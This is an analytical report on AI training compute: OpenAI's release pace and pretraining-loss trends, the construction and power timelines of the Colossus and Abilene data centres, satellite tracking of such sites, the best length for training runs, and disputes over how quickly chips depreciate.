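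Epoch AI expected the smaller runs to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and each further increase after that would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with far more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published a compute figure for GPT-6 that would confirm or refute this prediction.

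### Releases every few weeks

The table lists some of OpenAI's main releases. Several of the dates come from Epoch AI's record of the models with the highest capability scores.

| Model | Release | Gap since the row above | Hardware OpenAI named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | | |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 102 weeks | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 23 weeks | |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 14 weeks | |
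| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 weeks | Hopper and Blackwell |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 8 weeks | Blackwell |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 4 weeks | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 4–8 weeks | Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early November 2026 | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | | |

On 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra was still new, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described its mixed reception. The chips and sites behind the GPT-6 series are not publicly known.

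OpenAI released five models in seven months, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with an average gap of seven and a half weeks. Nvidia began shipping only one new generation, Blackwell Ultra, in volume during that time, so a yearly chip cycle can't explain that many releases. The gaps were also too short for a separate pretraining run of two to four months before each release, unless the runs overlapped.

The models still improved. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1. Each is the version of its model that uses the most computing per answer, so the comparison is fairly even. Judging by measurements OpenAI published in November 2026, hardly any of this gain seems to have come from better pretraining.

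### What OpenAI measured

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining results going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argued that AI companies should use a single measure, perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki wrote that publishing the numbers would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

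Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

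OpenAI tested models on a fixed set of text from its own private code. Since the code isn't public, it should not have been in the models' training data. In the recorded GPT-4.5 discussion, researcher Daniel Selsam had already called the internal codebase the company's best test of this kind. The team trusted loss more than benchmarks, according to a summary of the discussion by Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs.

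Some of the values appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Level at which major mathematical results began | about 0.76 | 47% |
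| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In a reply titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Models with about the same loss can still differ greatly in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

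The losses of OpenAI's models also fit Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception, scoring much better than the models around it. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2.

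### How METR reached its figure of seven times faster

Two days later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR plotted the loss of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR left out an unreleased internal model that appears on OpenAI's chart.

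At the later rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in the nine months to November 2026, a drop that would take more than five years at the earlier rate. Ordinary scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, predict the opposite pattern, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

The factor of seven is much less certain than the fact that the loss has fallen faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The fit matters because GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. Counting only OpenAI's best model at each date would show a big improvement in early 2025, then no progress for more than a year, then a rapid fall in loss.

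It's also unclear whether the chart corrects for the new way of dividing text into tokens that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the models from GPT-4o onwards look worse than GPT-4 and flatten the early part of the curve. It would not explain the improvement during 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that newer models might do better on OpenAI's code simply because they were trained on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of this in models whose parameters anyone can download. Their scores on code, web pages and other text were closely related. OpenAI's models could be different, but the acceleration is probably real.

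### How much new hardware could explain

The timing fits a hardware explanation quite well. If Blackwell racks became reliable enough for long training runs in the autumn of 2025, a model trained for three or four months and then post-trained would be released in early 2026. METR's breakpoint falls in February 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which it said was trained on Blackwell racks. OpenAI was also adding capacity at Abilene, Texas, during this period.

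GPT-4.5 is the main problem for this explanation, because OpenAI trained it on Hopper chips in 2024 and reached roughly the same loss as GPT-5.5 without Blackwell. Blackwell may have mattered more for making a strong base model affordable to run than for making it possible to train, since a Blackwell rack can hold a much larger model than a Hopper server can. GPT-4.5 was too expensive for OpenAI to keep offering, but it could offer GPT-5.5 as a regular product.

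In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and considers it a mistake that METR's report left this explanation out. SemiAnalysis had similarly written in late 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale run for a widely used new model since GPT-4o. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new base model code-named Spud as the product of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements at once, and then used computing power that had built up in the meantime for several larger runs.

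This would be hardware overhang without a deliberate pause. The chips were arriving all along, but the sudden improvement came when OpenAI learned to use them for pretraining. A forecast based only on Nvidia's shipments could have been wrong by a year or more.

A rough calculation shows that gw's explanation is plausible. By OpenAI's naming convention, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a tenfold increase in compute, and it lowered the loss by 0.08. If each later tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same amount, the fall of 0.12 since February 2026 would require about 30 times more effective compute, or more if returns have diminished.

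Better methods could provide some of this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they improved efficiency 44-fold, almost doubling it every year. Two years at that rate would multiply effective compute by about 3.5, leaving a factor of eight or nine to come from more raw compute.

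OpenAI could have found that much compute without a new chip generation, because GPT-4.5 was already meant to be a tenfold step up from GPT-4. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while the industry's largest runs grew about fivefold a year. OpenAI could therefore have done much larger runs than it was doing. The calculation is only a rough guide, partly because Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP frontier run.

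Anthropic's record also makes a new chip generation look less important. Techkoll reports from METR's comparison that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and that its decline sped up less clearly in 2026. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Still, the difference suggests that OpenAI's long flat stretch came more from trouble with its own pretraining than from the chips on the market.

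AI may also have sped up the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research, and in his post, Pachocki raises the possibility of an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. AI assistance could become the main cause of further gains, but the two years of human research then coming into use could explain the start of the acceleration without it.

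Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle the dispute. If the newer models fell on the old curve, OpenAI had just used more compute, and if they fell below it, the company had found better methods or data. Outsiders would still need the dates of the runs to know whether the compute came from new chips or old ones.

### Clusters for base models, other causes for releases

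New base models still need large clusters, but a new cluster is no longer a reliable sign that a new base model is coming soon. OpenAI planned GPT-4.5 around new hardware. For the next year or so, it put much of its growing computing power into experiments and post-training. It returned to improving its base models in 2026, when both its methods and its Blackwell clusters were ready. OpenAI can also find capacity in ways that a chip roadmap wouldn't show. gentic.news reported that the company halted its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for the launch of Spud.

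Release dates have depended much more on post-training and competition. A release can also follow pretraining quickly. OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining Spud by late March 2026, and it released the model as GPT-5.5 in April. GPT-4.5 launched about five months after its pretraining ended. An evaluator who expected the same gap for GPT-5.5 would have been months late for its launch.

Pachocki's proposal would tie safety work to loss instead of dates. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A company can usually forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones, so it would know in advance that it was approaching a limit, but regulators and outside auditors would know only if the company told them.

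A limit on loss alone would miss much progress. Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If OpenAI's models behave the same way, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of improvement. OpenAI could have released everything from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 without coming near a new limit on loss.

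## Colossus and Stargate Abilene: how construction and power set start dates

Elon Musk's company xAI set up one of the largest AI sites in the United States by moving into existing buildings in Memphis, Tennessee, and generating much of its own electricity. OpenAI's partners built another of the largest sites, in Abilene, Texas, as a new campus on bare land.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and its AI business, now called SpaceXAI, owns the chips in Memphis. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

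The table draws on Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which date each phase from satellite images, permits and company statements. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, and a Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5. The power column includes only power for the computing equipment, which Epoch AI calls IT power.

| Site | In operation | Months since work began | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) |
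|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 4 | 100,000 | 139 |
| | February 2025 | 10 | 200,000 | 278 |
| | July 2025 | 15 | 276,000 | 340 |
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 | 8 | 278,000 | 239 |
| | April 2026 | 13 | 556,000 | 490 |
| | June 2026 | 16 | 1,112,000 | 946 |
| Abilene, Building 1 | September 2025 | 16 | 127,000 | 103 |
| Building 2 | December 2025 | 19 | 255,000 | 206 |
| Buildings 3–4 | May 2026 | 24 | 509,000 | 412 |
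| Buildings 5–6 | September 2026 | 27 | 764,000 | 618 |
| Buildings 7–8 | November 2026 | 29 | 1,019,000 | 824 |

### Colossus 1: a factory conversion

xAI started work on a former Electrolux factory in Memphis in April 2024. In July Musk announced that training had begun on 100,000 H100s, and July is the date usually given for that milestone. It looks too early. Epoch AI estimates that about 25,000 were running on 11 August and the full 100,000 on 2 September. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, gives 122 days for this phase, against about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data centre.

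Electricity was the hardest thing to get quickly. A substation connects a site to the high-voltage grid. According to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, an analysis of permit records, the local utility needed 12 to 18 months to build one, but xAI built its own in 97 days. xAI also brought in gas turbines. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway* reports 12 at the site, each producing about 16 megawatts.

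xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000 chips were ready. Epoch AI notes that the company had tried to train it with Oracle's cloud service, then bought its own chips to go faster. Grok 3 needed the new cluster and followed it closely, so this is a good example of hardware setting the date of a model.

SpaceXAI still owns Colossus 1, but its *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced in May that Anthropic would get access to the site's more than 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic took all of the capacity and planned to use it to serve Claude subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026).

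### Colossus 2: power from across the state line

Work on Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, began in February 2025 beside another existing building. Scientific American reports that the grid could not supply enough electricity on xAI's schedule. In July, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant six miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Cleanview found that Colossus 2 still had no utility power as of May 2026.

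The first 110,000 Blackwell GPUs came online in October 2025. SpaceX says this took 91 days, but nearly eight months had passed since land clearing began. Counting back 91 days from Epoch AI's October date gives 20 July, around the time xAI bought the power plant. Record construction times like this depend a lot on which start date the company uses.

Musk's public statements are less reliable than SpaceX's filing. In January 2026 he called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster, as Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* reported. Epoch AI put its IT power at 239 megawatts that month. SpaceX's filing gives 1.0 gigawatt for both Colossus sites combined at the end of March, and that figure is based on the rated draw of the installed chips, not the power they were using.

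By late November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest known AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

The SpaceX filing, which mentions events from May, lists Grok-5 among the models still in training there. Musk had said in November 2025 that it would come out in the first quarter of 2026. By the time of the filing, the first part of the cluster had been running for at least seven months, longer than the gap between Colossus 1's first phase and Grok 3.

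### Abilene: a campus in eight parts

Crusoe's contractors began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024. The site had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022, enough for the first two buildings. A one-gigawatt substation and ten gas turbines followed for the other buildings.

Oracle started delivering Blackwell racks in June 2025, while Building 1 was still unfinished. In July, OpenAI said it had begun early training and inference work on them. Building 1 was fully running by late September, with about 50,000 GPUs. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 75% of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates from the pace of earlier buildings that the last two opened around 1 November, but Oracle had not given a date.

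Abilene is a likely site for at least some of OpenAI's training on Blackwell. Only two buildings were operating there when OpenAI reportedly finished pretraining GPT-5.5 in March 2026. If OpenAI pretrained the model at Abilene, it used at most a quarter of the planned campus.

In early 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Abilene would grow to 2.2 gigawatts, with 400,000 Rubin chips by 2027, according to Epoch AI's older database. OpenAI later pulled out of the expansion. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the owner and user of the adjoining site and expects it to open in September 2027. Anyone who used the old plan to predict OpenAI's first big Rubin run would have counted on capacity that is now listed as Microsoft's.

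### Which step was slowest

Getting power was the slowest step at Colossus 1 and in the first phase of Colossus 2. Satellite images of Colossus 2 from September 2025 show that 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, were in place before the turbines were fully connected. Cooling may have delayed the next phase, since the first array of large outdoor coolers was almost complete in January and running by April. It's hard to be sure, because Epoch AI partly relies on the cooling equipment to judge when the chips are running.

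Changes to cooling equipment can also take working chips offline. In autumn 2025 xAI removed some of the chillers at Colossus 1 and installed cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that the site lost about a quarter of its capacity for several weeks.

Abilene had enough power for its first phase, and construction took longest. The first racks arrived before the interior work was due to finish, so the late arrival of Blackwell probably didn't delay OpenAI much at this site. Two later buildings, 3 and 4, looked complete from outside in March 2026, and Building 4 was due by then, according to a regulatory filing. But Oracle still counted only 200 megawatts in operation on 22 April, probably because equipment was still being installed and tested indoors.

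xAI's approach to power was quick partly because regulators allowed it. Environmental and civil rights groups took legal action over turbines without permits. For the permanent plant of 41 turbines, SpaceXAI went through more than seven months of regulatory review before it received a permit in March 2026. A developer in a stricter state might have to wait for that permit before switching anything on.

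Building in phases makes these delays matter less for training. Two Abilene buildings at 40% utilisation can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 days, so OpenAI did not need to wait for the other six before starting a frontier run. A company also has a financial reason to use each building as soon as it opens, since idle chips lose value. The opening of a campus's first large phase is therefore a better estimate of when training starts than the completion of the whole campus.

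### The argument that bigger clusters will slow growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that AI companies' computing power would soon grow more slowly, because larger projects take longer. It estimated the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, at different levels of investment.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
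| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

This is roughly one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

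The five-year delay depends heavily on how investors behave. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay because the waits between investments add up. It reasons that nobody knows how much a much larger cluster will earn, so investors will fund perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait for the company to deploy a product and see the returns before deciding on the next step. The second phase of Colossus 1 already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much.

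Epoch AI acknowledged that better forecasts of economic returns could spare investors the wait, and that companies can shorten construction, as Colossus showed. It also allowed that each tenfold step might add only four months instead of eight, although its headline estimate is a year. The argument applies to a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers devoted a larger share of their chips to them.

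The construction part of the argument has held up well. Colossus 1 took about four months to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 took about 16 months to reach 1.1 million. At Abilene, expanding to eight times the compute of the first building took another 13 months.

Investors did not wait for returns, however. xAI began Colossus 2 in the same month it released Grok 3, before it could know what Colossus 1 would earn. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI business had $818 million in revenue and an operating loss of about $2.5 billion, but its capital spending was still $7.7 billion. Overlapping projects can keep total computing power growing quickly even if each one takes longer.

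Epoch AI found that the record for the most compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. The record for power doubled only every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*. More efficient chips account for most of the difference, so new chip generations still matter when power is scarce.

A slowdown could still come. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Money may also become scarcer. Epoch AI concluded in an August study that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but it found in a June study that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at this pace. The longest delays in Epoch AI's table,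 for new chip factories, apply to investments about ten times the size of Abilene or Colossus 2, so these sites are too small to test that part of the forecast.

### What outsiders can see in advance

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimate how much heat they can remove, and convert this into power and then into a likely number of chips. Other signs are rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. Free low-resolution images, taken every few days, are detailed enough to show land clearing and new roofs.

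Documents often reveal plans earlier than images do:

- A Memphis utility document from May 2025 shows that it was studying between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts of grid power for Colossus 2, five months before the first chips came online there.
- Air permits list generators and turbines, sometimes with blueprints. The permit for the Southaven plant gives a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.
- Property records helped The Information find xAI's third building in December 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025) reported.
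- SpaceX's filing gives the number and type of chips in each phase, though investors got these details only after the first two phases were running.

These records have gaps. *The Factory That Changed Everything* found neither of xAI's newer parcels in the local building permit system. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

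Epoch AI's power estimates for the sites it covers are fairly accurate, and about 80% should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For Abilene, it had six separate estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

### Forecast dates against the record of 2026

Those error ranges apply to power, not to dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five sites would reach one gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's later records can be used to check these forecasts. The right-hand column assumes that total power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, Epoch AI's usual range. For New Carlisle, it also assumes that power grew in line with compute.

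| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | What later records imply |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | About March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Below 1 GW in late November |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | Below 1 GW in late November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

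All five were late, by roughly two months to more than eight. Some of the error may come from Epoch AI revising its estimate of a site's size, especially at Atlanta, which it had expected to barely reach a gigawatt. But the errors are all in the same direction, and construction had already begun at every site when Epoch AI made the forecasts. Adding two to six months to forecast dates like these seems sensible.

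Some industry-wide estimates are much gloomier. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (February 2026) covered a report by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the data centres due in 2026 could be delayed. Up to 11 gigawatts of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction. SemiAnalysis replied that such forecasts take announcements at face value. This is persuasive, because data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so a site where construction hadn't started was never likely to open that year. Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by counting only sites where building has started.

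The Financial Times used satellite data from the analytics firm SynMax to identify major projects, including some for Microsoft and OpenAI, that were likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*. A delay of that length would be consistent with the five sites above.

### How much notice a visible site gives

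The first large phase came about 16 months after the first visible work at Abilene, eight months after it at Colossus 2 and four months after it at Colossus 1. A new campus can therefore give safety researchers and regulators a year's notice that a developer will be able to train a much larger model, but they may get only a few months if the company converts an existing building. Either way, they have time to hire evaluators or negotiate access to a model, but the start date is too uncertain to choose the week of an audit.

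After the first phase opens, observers can learn little more about timing from the site. A training run could begin that day or many months later, and a busy cluster could be training a model, running experiments or answering users. Timing is harder to infer at larger campuses because they can finish a run sooner. At 40% utilisation, all eight Abilene buildings together could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days, which is about the interval between free satellite images.

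The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one verification method among several for future AI agreements. The images could help inspectors check that a country or company had declared all its large sites. To learn what a developer was training, inspectors would need the developer's records or monitoring hardware inside the chips, such as the processor Petrie and Aarne propose.

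Satellite images may not show that a data center has a new user. Epoch AI examined Colossus 1 on 15 June 2026, about two weeks after it assumes Anthropic moved in, and found no major changes since February apart from some solar panels beside the building.

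## The dispute over how fast AI chips become obsolete

A company that expects much faster chips soon may put off a training run until it has them. Once it has bought chips, it wants to use them immediately, because each new Nvidia release makes them less competitive. The strength of both pressures depends on how quickly chips lose their value. The investor Michael Burry thinks they do so in two to three years, while the largest cloud companies assume five or six in their accounts.

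### The best length for a training run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) studies when a developer should start training a model that it has to finish by a fixed date. An earlier start leaves more time for training, but a later one lets the developer use better chips and methods.

Suppose the effective compute that a company can buy grows at a steady rate g. A run that starts at time S has a speed proportional to e^(gS) and keeps that speed until the deadline, T. Its total is then proportional to:

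e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting a day later makes each remaining day of training slightly more productive but leaves one fewer day to train. The total is largest when the gain from waiting equals the loss. The derivative of the total with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g. The best run therefore lasts 1/g, however far away the deadline is.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, g is about 1.39 and the best run lasts 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months. A company with a deadline in 12 months should spend about the first three months preparing.

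The result depends heavily on what improves while the company waits. Sevilla and colleagues worked out several cases, in which "chips" means computing power per dollar:

| What improves | Growth per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.3-fold | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 2.3-fold | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 3.7-fold | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.4-fold | 6.5 months |
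| The same, adding new chips during the run | 6.4-fold | 10.2 months |

The last case, added in May 2026, is a company that can add chips during a training run. Such a company doesn't need to wait for a bigger budget, so it can start earlier. It still has some reason to wait, because it may have to choose its algorithms at the start.

In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Emberson and Edelman (2025) updated the case in which both chips and algorithms improve. They assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or about fourfold combined. This gave a limit on training runs of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI found that training times for 38 large language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025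 to September 2029.

Those figures also imply that a typical frontier training run would last more than seven months by late 2026. That is hard to reconcile with how often OpenAI releases models, unless the company overlapped its runs or reused its base models.

Chip improvements contribute little to the limit on how long a training run can sensibly last. With Emberson and Edelman's numbers, algorithms account for nearly four fifths of the growth rate. If only chips improved, a run could sensibly last 40 months. A long run is unattractive mostly because a competitor could start later with better methods.

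The pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all close to threefold or fourfold a year. Patel and Han's experiments with small models found slightly less than a doubling a year, which would raise the limit to about 13 months. If AI agents sped up algorithmic progress to tenfold a year, the limit would fall to less than five months, leaving evaluators less time to test saved copies of a model during training.

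A company also loses little effective compute if its training run is not the best length. At fourfold growth, a six-month run that ends on the same date as the 8.7-month run gets 94% as much effective compute, and a four-month run gets 79%. The formula is therefore more useful as an upper limit on training length than as a forecast of it.

It also assumes a fixed deadline, which many developers don't have. Sevilla and colleagues reply that companies start their training runs at different times, so the largest new model in any quarter will tend to come from the company whose run is closest to the best length. This argument holds if companies compete on compute alone, but OpenAI released GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the largest run does not always produce the most important model.

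Renting also changes the calculation, because a developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's chips can wait until near its deadline and then rent many more for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues did not study this case in depth. It matters more now that OpenAI and Anthropic use sites that other companies own, although a frontier run may need more of a site than a developer can rent at short notice.

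### Waiting for a particular chip

Chips improve in steps, so a developer often has a specific product to wait for. Suppose it has T months until its deadline, and a chip that is k times as fast will be usable in w months. Starting now on the old chips gives T months of work. Waiting gives k × (T − w), measured in months of work on the old chips. Waiting is better if:

w < T × (1 − 1/k)

With 12 months to go, the company should wait for a chip three times as fast if that chip is less than eight months away. The table gives the longest worthwhile wait for other cases.

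| Time to deadline | Chip 2× as fast | Chip 3× as fast | Chip 5× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 months | 2.7 months | 3.2 months |
| 6 months | 3.0 months | 4.0 months | 4.8 months |
| 12 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months | 9.6 months |

Developers that release models every few months are in the top rows, so waiting helps them only if the new chip is almost ready. The right value of k is also probably lower than the per-chip speed-up Nvidia advertises, because a company with a fixed budget or power supply has to compare computing per dollar or per megawatt.

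Delays can easily make waiting the wrong choice. In the earlier 12-month case, the company could wait for a chip three times as fast, which Nvidia promises to deliver in six months. If the chip arrives on time, waiting gives the company the equivalent of 18 months of computing on the old chip by the deadline, compared with 12 if it starts now. If the chip is three months late, waiting gives only nine. If it is six months late, as usable Nvidia hardware typically has been, the deadline arrives before training can begin.

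Switching chips during the run avoids much of this risk. The company trains on the old chips for six months, saves the model and continues on the new ones, which gives it 24 months' worth of computing. Engineers can lose weeks making the software work on both kinds of chip, but a company that can switch still has little reason to wait.

The inequality also leaves out the work the old chips could do during the wait, such as serving users, running experiments or testing the current model's safety. If a month of such work is worth half as much to the company as a month of training, the longest worthwhile wait in the 12-month case rises from 8 months to 9.6. This wait is the most natural opportunity for safety work that a new chip could create, since the company has spare computing power and a reason not to start its next big run. However, only the company knows how it uses those months.

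### How long chips stay in use for frontier training

Developers keep using chips for frontier training well after the next generation appears. Epoch AI measured the frontier lifespan of each chip design, from its release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute at release, and found 149 such models, trained on 14 chip designs.

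| Chip designs | Number | Median lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |

Epoch AI left out the other two designs because developers had trained a frontier model on each within the previous seven months and might still be using them. It chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between frontier models trained on the same design were shorter than that.

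A median of 3.9 years is nearly twice the usual two-year gap between Nvidia's new designs. It also fits OpenAI's statement that it used Hopper chips for GPT-5.2, which came out about three years after Hopper launched and a year after Blackwell began shipping in volume.

Five designs are a small sample, and several things could shift the result. Companies publish models weeks or months after they finish training them, so the true training lifespans are a little shorter. Epoch AI identified the chips behind only 64 of the 88 frontier models in the relevant group, although just nine of the other 24 could have affected its findings. Someone could still train a frontier model on a design that Epoch AI counted as finished.

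The study covers a period when Nvidia released new designs less often. Yearly upgrades could shorten chips' lifespan, particularly if models come to depend on the larger memory of newer racks. But developers now do much more post-training and experimentation, and some of that work runs well on older chips. A measure based on the last frontier model trained on a chip excludes this use.

### Burry's charge against the cloud companies

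A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the server's useful life, a practice accountants call depreciation. A $36,000 server adds $6,000 a year to expenses if its life is set at six years, or $12,000 a year if it is set at three. The longer life makes profits look higher for the first three years, but the company pays the same amount of cash either way.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the big cloud companies of overestimating how long their chips last. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to The Wealth Advisor's *'Big Short' Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 this would overstate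 Oracle's profits by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

Burry's main argument was that Nvidia releases new products every two or three years, so companies should not be lengthening the estimated useful lives of older ones. SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all raised their estimates from three or four years to six between 2020 and 2024. The companies' estimates later diverged.

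| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Cut some from 6 years in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 4–5 years in 2025 |
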